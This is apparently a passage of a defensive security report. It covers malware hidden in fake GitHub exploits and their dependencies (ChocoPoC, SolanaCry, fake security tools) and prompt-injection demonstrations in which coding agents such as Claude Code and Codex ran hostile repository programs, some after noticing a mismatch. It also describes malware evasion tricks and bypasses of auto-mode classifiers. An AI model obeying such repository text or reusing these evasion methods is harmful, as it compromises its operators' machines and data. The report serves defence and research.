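In September 2026, a Russian news report, *Вредоносный код спрятали среди ИИ, крипты и эксплойтов* (Antipov, 2026), described another malware campaign, RepoGhost, which involved 52 GitHub repositories. Its lures included exploits, AI projects and cryptocurrency projects.

Attackers had another opportunity in October, with the critical PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before PHP released its fixes, and that PoCs were already appearing. It is unclear whether criminals also published fake PHP2Shell exploits, but conditions were at least as good for them as in July 2024, since a great many people urgently needed to know whether their servers were vulnerable.

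In November, the antivirus company Dr. Web reported a campaign that had infected more than 2,000 Windows computers through fake security tools on GitHub. The malware disables the computer's defenses (Paganini, 2026, *Fake GitHub Security Tools Infect Over 2,000 PCs With Malware*). The repositories offered tools for scanning, security testing and log analysis (Capstone Technologies Group, *Fake security tools on GitHub push backdoors and infostealers*). One was a script for tidying up the output of Fscan, a network scanner. A validation agent could download such a script even if it got all its exploits from a reviewed collection, so a limit on exploit sources has to cover helper tools too.

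The campaign had been running for about two years and had originally targeted cryptocurrency users with games, bots and cheats, so many of the 2,000 victims may have nothing to do with security. Capstone Technologies Group, an IT services company, points out that people who do work in security are attractive targets because their administrator rights and VPN connections can give attackers access to their clients' networks.

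The malware included AsyncRAT, a widely used remote access trojan, and a program that replaces cryptocurrency addresses when the user copies them. An infostealer collected browser data and the settings of VPN and FTP programs, and sent them out through a Telegram bot. Because Telegram is a legitimate messaging service, a rule that blocks only unfamiliar addresses could miss this traffic, but one that allows traffic only to the target would block it.

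The attackers hid their code in Python scripts, Go source files and Visual Studio project files by putting long stretches of blank space before it, so a person would have to scroll far to the side to see it. This may work less well on an agent, which reads the file's text, not just what fits on a screen. But some agents' tools cut off long lines to save space, and the malicious code could be in the part they cut. An agent can avoid this by searching for unusually long lines before it reads the file.

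Some of the Visual Studio projects also contained a pre-build event, a command that runs automatically before the software compiles. Developers use these events for routine jobs such as preparing files, but here they ran the malware, so building the tool infected the user's computer even if the user never started the tool.

Sophos' *The strange tale of ischhfd83* describes the same method in Sakura RAT, a supposed hacking tool that the company examined after a customer asked about it. The tool wouldn't work if built, because much of it was empty, but the pre-build field of its project file contained a long string of hidden code. Trend Micro also found project files with malicious commands that ran during compilation and created another script for the next stage of the attack.

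For a validation agent, a check just before the exploit runs may therefore come too late. PTHelper, for example, compiles exploits automatically and leaves only the final run to the tester. This is reasonable for a simple source file from ExploitDB, where compiling normally only produces a program. With a full project from GitHub, the review or approval has to come before the build and cover the project files as well as the exploit's source code.

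## ChocoPoC and malware hidden in an exploit's dependencies

ChocoPoC is a remote access trojan that attackers delivered through the packages an exploit needs. YesWeHack and the security company Sekoia described it in a joint report on July 1, 2026. They found seven GitHub repositories, published between November 2025 and June 2026, that offered exploits for prominent vulnerabilities. The exploit scripts contained little or nothing malicious, so a reviewer could have read every line and still missed the trojan. The malware came from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, when the user installed the exploit's requirements.

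### How YesWeHack found it

YesWeHack contributes to Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner whose users write and share its detection templates. On June 25, 2026, shortly after the company published a template for Joomla, a system for building websites, a GitHub user pointed its analysts to two PoCs for a critical flaw in a Joomla plugin. The user asked whether the analysts could write a template to detect the flaw.

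The analysts avoided the second PoC because they checked its dependencies before running anything. The PoC was a day old, and its owner had opened a GitHub account two weeks earlier and set all activity to private. It had one unfamiliar dependency, a package called frint that had been on PyPI for about a month. frint required another new package, skytext, which was supposed to add color to terminal text.

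skytext came only in compiled form. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, gave zero detections. The analysts opened the compiled file anyway in Ghidra, a tool for taking programs apart, and found disguised code and several encrypted blocks of data, which a package for colored text has no use for.

The user who suggested the PoC was probably innocent. The analysts first suspected a trick, but decided that the user had passed on a public exploit without knowing about the dependency, as many researchers and tracking bots do. An honest person's recommendation is therefore weak evidence that an exploit is safe.

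### The seven repositories

GitHub's search found no other repositories that used the two packages. The investigators then downloaded every requirements file from the 2025 and 2026 entries in an archive that lists GitHub exploits by CVE number, and found two more. An agent that looked for exploits in the same archive would also have found the malicious repositories.

The investigators found other repositories through shared accounts and email addresses. They also linked the campaign to an earlier case that a Chinese researcher known as Ch1ngg had analyzed in March 2026.

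| Published | Vulnerability | Malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | FortiWeb (CVE-2025-64446) | slogsec, logcrypt.cryptography |
| December 8, 2025 | React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) | slogsec, logcrypt.cryptography |
| December 31, 2025 | MongoBleed (CVE-2025-14847) | slogsec, logcrypt.cryptography |
| May 29, 2026 | PAN-OS (CVE-2026-0257) | frint, skytext |
| June 10, 2026 | Ivanti Sentry (CVE-2026-10520) | frint, skytext |
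| June 16, 2026 | Check Point VPN (CVE-2026-50751) | frint, skytext |
| June 24, 2026 | Joomla SP Page Builder (CVE-2026-48908) | frint, skytext |

YesWeHack dates the Check Point repository to June 2025, evidently a slip, since the CVE is from 2026.

The investigators have high confidence that one actor was behind all seven. The two campaigns used different GitHub accounts and packages, but the malware in both had the same internal markers, the same check on where it was running, and the same identifier for the online storage entry that held the trojan. A single actor is likely, but two groups sharing a kit could also have produced these matches.

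Sources differ on how the attackers got their GitHub and PyPI accounts. UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026), a notice from a University of Texas security center, describes them as compromised developer accounts that made the repositories look more credible. YesWeHack also mentions compromised accounts but concludes that the attackers apparently opened disposable accounts with leaked email addresses. The two-week-old account behind the Joomla exploit fits YesWeHack's conclusion better, and it gave the repository no credibility.

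### From the requirements file to the trojan

The repository's requirements file lists frint. When the user runs pip, Python's package installer, it downloads frint and skytext, a transitive dependency that frint requires.

At this point the malware is on the test machine but hasn't started. YesWeHack's analysis of the code places the first malicious activity at the moment the user runs the exploit, although YesWeHack also writes in one place that installation triggers the infection. When the exploit runs, Python loads the compiled part of skytext into memory and calls its start-up function, as it does with any compiled module. The function decrypts five small scripts and adds a start-up hook to the Python installation, a set of files that Python runs every time it starts. The files imitate those of a standard packaging tool, and the malware changes their dates so that they don't look new.

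The next time Python starts, the hook opens a second, hidden Python process. This process downloads the trojan from Mapbox, a legitimate mapping service where the attackers had stored it as a dataset entry. As with the fake LDAPNightmare exploit, taking apart the downloaded files would not have revealed the final malware.

YesWeHack estimates that the attackers created the Mapbox key for the first campaign's download around December 5, 2025, more than two weeks after the first repository appeared. This gap is unexplained. The attackers may have used an earlier key that the investigators didn't find. They may also have added or changed the malware after publishing the repository, in which case an early reviewer would have seen something different from what later users got.

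### What the trojan steals

ChocoPoC collects saved passwords, cookies, autofill data and browsing history from Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox. It also searches the user's folders for text files, Markdown documents and certain databases, and gathers command history, network settings and the list of running processes. The attackers can run any command or Python code on the machine and upload whole folders from it.

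A validation agent's test machine rarely needs a browser profile with saved passwords, but agents often keep their notes and draft reports in text or Markdown files, which the trojan looks for. If an agent works in an interactive command line, the command history may also contain targets' addresses and any passwords the agent typed in commands.

Instructions and small amounts of data travel through Mapbox, so the traffic resembles ordinary use of the service. The malware also looks up Mapbox's address through encrypted web requests, which bypasses monitoring of normal address lookups. A rule that allowed connections only to the target would have blocked this traffic, as it would have blocked the fake security tools' Telegram traffic.

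### Why a reused environment is dangerous

The trojan arrives only when Python starts again after the exploit has run. An agent that ran the exploit once in a new container and then deleted it might have escaped the trojan. But agents start Python often. If the exploit failed and the agent retried with a corrected command, the second attempt would have activated the hook.

If the operator reuses the environment for the next job, every later Python program starts the malware, including a clean exploit run for another client. An investigator might blame the wrong exploit. Uninstalling frint and skytext would probably leave the hook in place, because the malware wrote it outside those packages.

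Python developers often give each project a virtual environment, a separate folder for its packages. This may keep the hook away from other projects, but it doesn't protect the rest of the machine. The risk is greater if the agent runs from the same Python installation as the exploits, because restarting the agent would also start the malware.

### Why testing the package alone showed nothing

Before doing anything harmful, the compiled part of skytext checked the names of the files that Python had loaded and continued only if one matched the name of the lure's exploit script. It also checked for signs that an analyst was running it in a debugger.

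Automatic scanners commonly install a package in a sandbox, load it and watch what happens. The malware in skytext would have stayed inactive in such a test because the exploit script would not have been loaded. According to YesWeHack, this is why testing the package in isolation triggered neither malicious behavior nor a detection. Its zero detections on VirusTotal were therefore not evidence that it was safe.

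The check depended on the script's name, so an agent that happened to save the exploit under a different name might have avoided infection. An analyst who renamed the script before testing it would have wrongly concluded that it was clean. A useful test has to run the whole exploit as a user would, with its original files and dependencies, on a disposable machine.

Malware that runs only in its intended environment had appeared by 2024, when Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious PyPI packages targeting highly specific MacOS machines* (2024) described packages written for particular Apple computers. The method has since become harder to detect. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) covers a campaign called DevGating, which researchers at the security company Island traced back to September 25, 2026. It involved eight packages in four waves, one of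 which delivered a remote access trojan.

In the latest wave, the attackers split the malware between two packages from different PyPI accounts. One was a working mail reader with malicious data disguised as a settings file, and the other contained the code that loaded the data. A scanner that examined either package alone would have found nothing clearly malicious. If one was removed from PyPI, the attackers could still pair the other with a new package.

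The DevGating malware also needed a key, which it took from the name of a module that Python loads along with *requests*, a popular package for sending web requests. Developers' programs have often loaded *requests* already, so the malware can find its key there, but not in a scanner that tests the mail reader alone. Island's researchers say they had not seen malware take its key from the victim's dependencies before, though ChocoPoC's use of the exploit's file name is similar.

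The DevGating packages posed as general developer tools, and The Hacker News doesn't connect them with exploits. But many exploits for web applications use *requests*, so an exploit that depended on such a package could easily meet the package's condition.

Reading the packages by hand is slow and can fail too. CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, published an analyst's account of examining a malicious Python package whose name was one letter short of a genuine one. The analyst already had good reason to suspect the package, and quickly found odd lines by comparing it with the original. The analyst then spent time on a file of unreadable data, ruled out the obvious explanations and asked for help, before going back to the original archives and discovering a second deception.

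### What the download counts show

According to YesWeHack, skytext had about 2,400 downloads, most of them on Linux. The number of infected machines may have been lower, because download counts can include downloads by security scanners, registry mirrors and researchers investigating the package. The malware also would not have started for a user who installed the package but never ran the exploit.

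The timing of the downloads is better evidence that the lures worked on somebody. Downloads of frint and skytext rose after flaws in FortiSandbox, Ivanti Sentry and the Joomla plugin were disclosed, as exploits for them appeared. None of the seven known repositories claimed to exploit FortiSandbox, so the investigators may have missed some lures.

Both packages also had a peak on May 5, the day the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a serious Linux flaw called Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities under attack. YesWeHack suggests this was an earlier wave. But it found no lure for Copy Fail, and the first repository it knows of with these packages dates from more than three weeks later.

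slogsec, from the first campaign, had a peak on March 25. YesWeHack connects this with a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. But Ch1ngg published an analysis of malware that used slogsec the very next day, so some of those downloads may have come from people investigating it.

### Whether the exploits worked

Accounts of the campaign disagree on whether the exploits worked against their targets. UT Austin RSOC says the exploit code in each repository ran as advertised. It bases its notice on the investigation by YesWeHack and Sekoia and doesn't mention any tests of its own.

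Most other coverage calls the exploits fake. *Ne mangez pas les ChocoPoC !* (Baba Aissa, 2026) uses the French equivalent, and *Hackers Hide Password Stealer Malware In PoC Exploit Code* (Expert Insights, 2026) describes a trojan inside fake exploits. *New ChocoPoC trojan targets security researchers with fake exploit code* (SC Media, 2026) also calls the code seemingly harmless. "Fake" could mean that the exploits did not work, or only that their real purpose was to infect the user.

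YesWeHack calls the repositories fake and says that hiding malware in a dependency lets attackers keep the visible exploit almost entirely benign. It doesn't report running any of the seven exploits against a vulnerable system, so the claim that they worked, though plausible, is unconfirmed.

For MongoBleed, at least, the attackers had genuine code to copy. The flaw lets someone without a password read parts of a MongoDB database server's memory. According to SANS, a security training organization, MongoDB disclosed and fixed it on December 19, 2025, and a researcher from Elastic Security published an exploit on December 26. The malicious repository appeared five days later.

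For a validation agent, the answer would have affected the verdict but not the danger to the test machine.

### The trojanized exploit inside MDUT Extend

Ch1ngg analyzed a case in which a trojanized MongoBleed exploit had become part of MDUT Extend, a Chinese community tool for testing database security. The tool's users, who already trusted it, could get the malware without ever visiting the malicious repository.

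YesWeHack calls this a double supply chain attack. Attackers first get a malicious package into an exploit, and then a tool's developers include the exploit in their software. The developers' reputation makes the exploit look safer than it did on GitHub, even if nobody has checked its dependencies.

This weakens the case for letting an agent use only established tools. Such a rule would have blocked the original repository but allowed MDUT Extend. The rule works only if the tool's developers review the exploits they borrow, including the packages those exploits install.

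Reimplementing an exploit is safer than reusing its code. A typical Nuclei template describes the requests to send to a target and the response to look for, so a template based on the Joomla exploit would not have needed frint. YesWeHack's customers would probably have been safe even if the analysts had missed the malware, but an analyst who ran the original exploit to see how it worked could still have been infected.

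### What an agent should do before installing requirements

Nobody has reported ChocoPoC infecting a validation agent, but an agent that followed normal instructions would have installed the malware with one command and started it with the next. An agent following Decepticon's rule to read the first 40 lines of a script might have seen a line that loaded an unfamiliar package. The package would not necessarily have looked suspicious, because exploit scripts often print colored text and many small packages do this.

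An agent can make the same checks as YesWeHack's analysts by listing all the packages, including transitive dependencies, and looking up when each one first appeared and who published it. UT Austin RSOC also recommends checking every package's age, maintainer and download history. If a package is new or obscure, the agent can stop and ask a person.

An age limit that rejected only packages less than 30 days old might have let frint through. YesWeHack says frint had appeared only a month before June 25, but it also reports that downloads peaked on May 5, seven weeks before that date, so the package was probably older than the analysts' description suggests.

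The check also has to come before installation. ChocoPoC stayed inactive until the exploit ran, but Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes Python packages that run malicious code as soon as someone installs them. Even using pip to list the packages it would install can run a package's code if pip has to build that package from source first. An agent can avoid this by accepting only prebuilt packages at this stage, but a prebuilt package can still be malicious, as skytext was.

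Reading the source files isn't enough if a package also contains compiled code. When a compiled module and a source file in the same folder have the same name, Python loads the compiled one, so a language model could approve a harmless source file that Python never uses. An agent that can't inspect compiled code should treat it as unreviewed, even when the rest of the package looks ordinary.

Often the agent doesn't need the package. Sending a web request to a Joomla site doesn't require colored text, so the agent could remove the package from the requirements and delete the lines that use it. If the exploit then failed, the obvious fix would be to put the package back, which the agent would have to avoid. It could instead write the request itself, as Decepticon does for simple web exploits.

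Checks on new packages won't catch malware in established ones. According to PyPI (2026), most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, which attackers either name after popular ones or share in the hope that people will install them. The packages frint and skytext are of the second kind. But attackers sometimes take over a widely used project and add malware to it.

In November 2026, attackers hijacked the Python package for Microsoft's official Agent Framework, which developers use to build AI agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the malicious versions ran a credential stealer every time Python started and looked for secrets from Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's automation service. A validation agent built on one of those versions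 could have been infected before it downloaded its first exploit.

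## Cases in which AI agents ran hostile code from a repository

Three cases from 2026 are relevant to whether an AI agent would notice a trap in a repository. In two, researchers demonstrated that they could get coding agents to run hostile programs. The third was a real malicious repository aimed at coding agents. These agents write, run and repair software for developers, but other tools can also be built on them. For example, PentestGPT runs on Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the two agents in the demonstrations.

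In all three cases, text in the repository presented a hostile program as part of the agent's task, which is a form of prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request, the files it opens and the output of its commands as one long text. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, says the model gives all of this text the same authority.

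Models catch some crude attacks. In May 2026, the maintainer of a Java testing tool was found to have added an instruction telling AI agents to delete the tool's tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organization, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not. An instruction that looks like ordinary documentation is harder to catch.

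### Claude Code and a project that needed setting up

The first demonstration came on June 25 from 0DIN, Mozilla's program for finding security flaws in AI systems. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. Claude Code installed the requirements, ran into an error, and followed the project's instructions for fixing it. The fix fetched and ran a command from outside the repository, which gave the simulated attacker a command line on the developer's machine with all the developer's permissions. The developer saw only two ordinary setup messages.

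Hall and Engelbrecht do not name the model or the permission mode (which determines what the agent may do without asking), but they say nobody had to approve a suspicious command. A stricter mode might not have helped much, because the command that triggered the attack looked like routine setup.

As with the fake LDAPNightmare exploit, the final malicious code was stored outside the repository. The attacker could replace it at any time without changing the repository's files, so a repository that was harmless when one agent tested it could infect the next agent.

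This case is new in that the agent started the malware while repairing an error. PentestAgent repairs failed exploits in much the same way, so an attacker could keep the first command harmless and put the malicious code in the repair step.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. Agents can easily show the scripts, but showing the fetched code is harder because a server can send harmless code when an agent inspects it and different code when the script runs.

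### Claude Code and Codex as security reviewers

AI Now's test, published on July 8, was closer to security work. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a hostile program along with material that made the program seem a normal part of checking the library. They then asked the agents to test the copy's security.

The tests covered Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Claude Code was in auto mode and Codex in auto-review. In both modes, an AI classifier allows commands it rates as safe and holds back those it rates as risky. At the time, users had to turn these modes on (The Hacker News, 2026).

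The attack worked with all four models, even though Milanov and Khlaaf had written it for Sonnet 4.6 and changed nothing for the others. The agents ran the hostile program without asking the user. Milanov and Khlaaf also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether they saw any prompt injection in the library's source code, and neither found any.

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it applies certain configuration files. This did not stop the attack, because ordinary documentation doesn't trigger the question. The attack also worked through the files that coding agents read as standing instructions for a project. A validation agent doesn't need a stranger's standing instructions, so its operator could delete such files from every downloaded repository before the agent opens it.

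AI Now says it repeated the attack successfully numerous times, but it published no success rate, so we can't tell how often the agents ran the program. The test also used geopy, which is an ordinary library and not an exploit repository. Milanov and Khlaaf ended the attack once the program had run and did not try to escape from a sandbox or gain further privileges. The Hacker News knew of no criminals using the method when it reported on the test in July.

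### Models that noticed something wrong and continued

In some of AI Now's runs, Sonnet 5 recognized that the added files were not part of the original geopy but did not judge them malicious, and it ran the program. In other runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the source code it supposedly came from, but still ran it.

Comparing the LDAPNightmare fake with the original would have exposed it. The most important result of the test for validation agents is that the malware ran even though Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 made this kind of comparison and got the right answers.

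AI Now doesn't explain why the models continued. They may have treated the mismatch as another finding for the security report. An operator reading that report would then have learned about the suspicious file after the agent had already run it.

The agent can compare the files, but the software that carries out its commands should refuse to start any program that is missing from the original or doesn't match its source. The model trying to finish the task shouldn't make that decision. If the software blocks a genuine exploit, the agent can ask a person or look for another version.

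Mahammadli argues that a more capable agent may simply be better at carrying out whatever instructions it receives. AI Now's results only partly support this. The older models also ran the program, and AI Now mentions no run in which Sonnet 4.6 noticed a mismatch. The newer Claude models seem to be better at noticing a mismatch but still don't seem to refuse reliably to run the program.

Techzine describes a limited test by the security company Island in which Claude Code downloaded a real malicious repository and its associated files, but noticed suspicious signs and stopped before launching the malware. Island's researchers caution that the test doesn't show how reliably coding agents detect such attacks.

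The outcome may have differed because AI Now designed its attack around the checks that Claude Code usually makes. AI Now points out that attackers can do this by testing a repository on the same model their victims use and changing whatever the model flags. They can prepare in the same way for a validation agent built on a widely available model.

### SolanaCry

SolanaCry, a real attack, used a GitHub repository that posed as a starter kit for applications on Solana, a blockchain. The security company AIR Security described the repository on October 29. According to *Никаких эксплойтов, только README* (Antipov, 2026), the attackers expected developers to ask an AI agent for a Solana application. The agent would search for a template, find the repository and follow its README, which contained a command to download and run a script.

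The script installed NetSupport Manager, a genuine program that administrators use to control computers remotely. The attackers had configured it to hide its notifications and restart after a reboot. It let them control the screen, transfer files and run commands. Thirteen of the 14 installed files were genuine and signed by the software's maker, and the other contained the attackers' settings, so checking digital signatures would have revealed little wrong.

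The repository was the first search result and had 286 stars, so Trend Micro's advice to be careful with repositories that have few stars would not have helped. Checking whether the repository contained the promised template would have been more useful, because the README had the command in its place.

It is unclear whether any agent installed SolanaCry. Antipov names no agent, model or permission mode, and says AIR Security presented no confirmed thefts. The download address had stopped working by the time the researchers examined it, so they recovered the script from a web archive. *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the victims' machines as Windows PCs, so the malware would probably have failed on the Kali Linux machines that many validation agents use.

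AIR Security had seen a similar installer in 2025 in fake material about TradingView, a financial charting service, and thinks the attackers adapted an old scheme to AI agents. They had little to change, since a person who followed the README would have been infected in the same way.

There is firmer evidence that agents install unchecked code on real company networks. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes an experiment with 8,265 files that websites publish for AI systems to read. Researchers found that 120 of the files pointed to unregistered software packages or domain names. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that only contacted the researchers' server.

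Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one of the packages. A few dozen more responses followed from other large companies and startups, and records of what started the installations showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved. The packages were harmless, but the agents had no good way of knowing that. A validation agent relies on the same kind of trust when it installs an exploit's dependencies.

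### Why human approval often fails

AI Now advises against letting an AI agent take in untrusted data if the agent can execute arbitrary code, has access to security-critical systems, or produces output that informs security decisions. A validation agent reads and runs strangers' code, and its verdict may determine which systems a company fixes first. Taken literally, the recommendation would rule out validation agents that use public exploits.

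AI Now doubts that it would work to have a person approve every command instead. It cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, and on how attention declines when people have to respond to a machine repeatedly. Many users also lack the training to recognize an attack. Requiring approval for each step would also defeat the purpose of using an agent, which is to have it work on its own.

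Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But in a study with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal requests, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

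Anthropic reaches the opposite conclusion to AI Now. It argues that the auto mode classifier is safer than a typical person who clicks through requests, because the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude Code had run AI Now's hostile program in this mode, although Anthropic had been strengthening the classifier.

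The study probably exaggerates how well people and the classifier would do against a disguised attack, because its commands were clearly dangerous, while those in the 0DIN and AI Now demonstrations looked ordinary. But the testers may have been less careful than usual, since they were working in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to read plans more carefully, although they may also reject a plan because they dislike the proposed solution. A validation agent could therefore give the operator fewer decisions, with more information for each, by asking for approval once per exploit. Before installing anything, it would show where the code came from, which packages it needs and which files the agent could not inspect.

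### What Anthropic and OpenAI have answered

AI Now informed both companies, although their programs for reporting security flaws don't cover its attack. Neither company had responded to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. Anthropic's August article on auto mode doesn't mention AI Now but presents evidence that the mode resists prompt injection.

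Anthropic commissioned the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review. OpenAI has since updated auto-review, which could change its result. The attacks were aimed at harms such as data theft, financial fraud and phishing, so the results are limited evidence of whether an agent would run a disguised program from a repository.

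A separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were deliberately difficult, and most real commands are harmless. But a validation agent that regularly downloads code from strangers is more likely than most agents to encounter an attack.

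Later that month, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Anthropic's Cat Wu had earlier told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", but Anthropic's published advice is more cautious. The company acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions, for example when it doesn't know enough about the user's environment. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

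### The case for a restricted environment

Willison and Rehberger accept that an agent will sometimes run malware, and want to limit what the malware can reach. They recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine, and keeping login keys and home folders away from them. They also recommend restricting outgoing connections and monitoring the agents.

Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, applies this approach to AI Now's attack. By default, Codex's sandbox blocks network access and prevents programs from writing outside the project folder. Vaughan argues that the hostile program could still have run there, but could not have sent data out or downloaded more malware. He also suggests a fixed rule that stops the agent from running any script in a repository it is reviewing, and advises against using auto-review on untrusted code.

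Mahammadli also argues that AI Now's results don't rule out defensive AI. He blames a common setup in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. He thinks developers should separate these powers. AI Now replies that sandboxes have their own flaws and can't be relied on as an impermeable barrier, especially in safety-critical settings.

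Separation is the more practical answer for a validation agent, but it can only be partial, because one machine still has to run the untrusted exploit. That machine does not need the customer's other passwords, the results of earlier tests or the key for the language model. These can stay on another machine, which sends the test machine an exploit and a target and receives the output. The output is also untrusted, because a hostile exploit can print instructions for the agent to read.

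### How far the cases apply to validation agents

The 0DIN demonstration is the closest to a validation agent's work, because the user wanted the agent to run the project. In AI Now's test, the agents could have reviewed the library without running the added program, so the attack had to persuade them that running it was part of the task. An attacker who publishes a trojanized exploit doesn't have to persuade a validation agent to run it, because the agent's task is to run exploits.

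An attack that uses a trojanized exploit doesn't need prompt injection, so training models to ignore hostile text would not stop an agent from running one. A reader made a similar point about Rehberger's attack, and Willison agreed that the model had followed no malicious instruction and had worked in an environment that an attacker had prepared.

Some of the proposed defenses also don't suit validation agents. The Hacker News suggests watching for an agent that runs a program only because of instructions in a README, but a validation agent normally learns how to run an exploit from the README. Vaughan's rule against running scripts from the repository would block every downloaded exploit, and a complete ban on network access would cut the agent off from its target. Auto mode checks whether an action fits what the user wants, which in this case is for the agent to run an exploit.

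Malware may also be harder to notice in an exploit than in geopy, a library for map coordinates that has no obvious reason to include an extra compiled program. An exploit may legitimately open connections, carry encoded data and start a command line on another machine, so a model has to work out whether each of these is directed at the target or at the test machine.

In other ways, validation agents are better prepared. Their developers expect them to handle attack code, and some agents, such as Decepticon and PentAGI, run it in containers. The setup tested in AI Now's demonstration had no sandbox between the hostile program and the machine. A good sandbox would have greatly limited what the program could reach.

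Prompt injection could undo this advantage if the agent has permissions outside the sandbox. A downloaded exploit has only the permissions of the container it runs in, but instructions in its README might lead the agent to run a "helper" elsewhere, turn on network access or supply a password. The demonstrations apply directly to this risk because they show agents using their own permissions on behalf of a repository's author. The rules that keep the exploit inside the sandbox therefore have to apply to the agent too.

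None of the researchers in these cases reports testing a validation agent with trojanized exploits. A useful test would mix trojanized and genuine exploits for the same vulnerabilities and record separately how often the agent noticed the malware, how often it stopped, and how many genuine exploits it refused. An agent that rejects everything suspicious would be safe but confirm few vulnerabilities. The test would also have to count runs in which the agent assessed the target correctly but the malware infected the test machine.

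## SecurePoC and the review of exploit code before it runs

SecurePoC is an open-source tool that searches exploit repositories for signs that the code attacks the person who runs it. A team at Leiden University built it after trying to measure how many malicious exploit repositories GitHub hosts. The team's estimates have ranged from 10.3% down to 1.9%, mainly because exploit code tends to look malicious even when it is genuine.

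### How much public exploit code is malicious

In April 2022 the team downloaded all the GitHub repositories it could find for CVEs from 2017 to 2021. The first version of its study, *Beyond the Surface* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022), counted 4,893 of 47,313 as malicious, or 10.3%, according to a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team (HKCERT, *Thousands of GitHub repositories deliver fake PoC exploits with malware*). The revised version of June 2023 counts 899 of 47,285, or 1.9%.

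The repositories were almost the same in both versions, but the team required stronger evidence in the revision. In the first version, 2,864 of the 150,734 IP addresses in the code matched entries on blocklists. An exploit can contain an address it never contacts, for example in a comment or help text. For the revision, the team checked by hand how the code used the addresses, and only 22 malicious ones remained.

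The team also revised its count of malicious compiled programs. The first version counted 2,164 in 1,398 repositories, but antivirus engines also detect the genuine exploits and hacking tools that testers look for. The revision excluded programs that VirusTotal had flagged as an exploit for the repository's own CVE or as a known hacking tool, which left 1,353 programs in 782 repositories. Programs accounted for at most 1,398 of the original 4,893 repositories, so most of the others were probably listed because of IP addresses.

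Even the lower figure includes some repositories that were not meant as real attacks. Forty-one of them came from Brazzell's experiment, which counted the people who ran unchecked exploits.

For SecurePoC, the team added newer repositories, covering CVEs from 2016 to August 2024, and estimated that about 2.5% were malicious. El Yadmani and colleagues give the size of the collection as 20,433 repositories in the abstract and 20,423 in the body of the paper. The collection is smaller than the earlier one because the team removed exact copies, which reduced the April 2022 download from 48,700 repositories to 9,392. The older study counted every copy of a repository, so its 1.9% is not directly comparable with the 2.5%.

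VirusTotal and AbuseIPDB, a database of reported IP addresses, flagged something in 1,973 of the newer repositories, or about 10%, which is close to the first estimate from 2022. Automatic labels seem to put the share at around 10%, and checking by hand lowers it to around 2%.

### The risk of running several repositories

If 2.5% of repositories are malicious, each one that an agent runs has a 97.5% chance of being safe. An agent that runs five unreviewed repositories has a chance of

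1 − 0.975^5 ≈ 12%

of running at least one malicious one. At the older rate of 1.9%, the chance is about 9%. After 50 repositories at 2.5%, it is 72%, and an agent that tests many systems could soon reach that number.

The calculation assumes that the agent makes each choice at random and independently. But attackers often publish several fakes for the same CVE, as Webrat's operators did, so an agent that has just run one is more likely to run another if it stays with that CVE. The risk is therefore below 12% for most CVEs and much higher for a few.

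Agents also skip the many repositories that contain nothing to run, some of which have only a README. The malicious share of the repositories an agent would run may therefore be higher than 2.5%. But some old malware no longer works because the server it depends on is gone.

Exploit code for new and famous vulnerabilities may be riskier to run than average. In *Anatomy of a Trojan Exploit* (February 2026), the free exploit database Exploit Intelligence Platform reports that trojanized exploits appear within days of a prominent disclosure. Most target critical flaws in products such as firewalls, VPNs and mail servers. Fakes may make up a large share of the first repositories, because a genuine exploit takes time to write and a fake needs only a convincing README.

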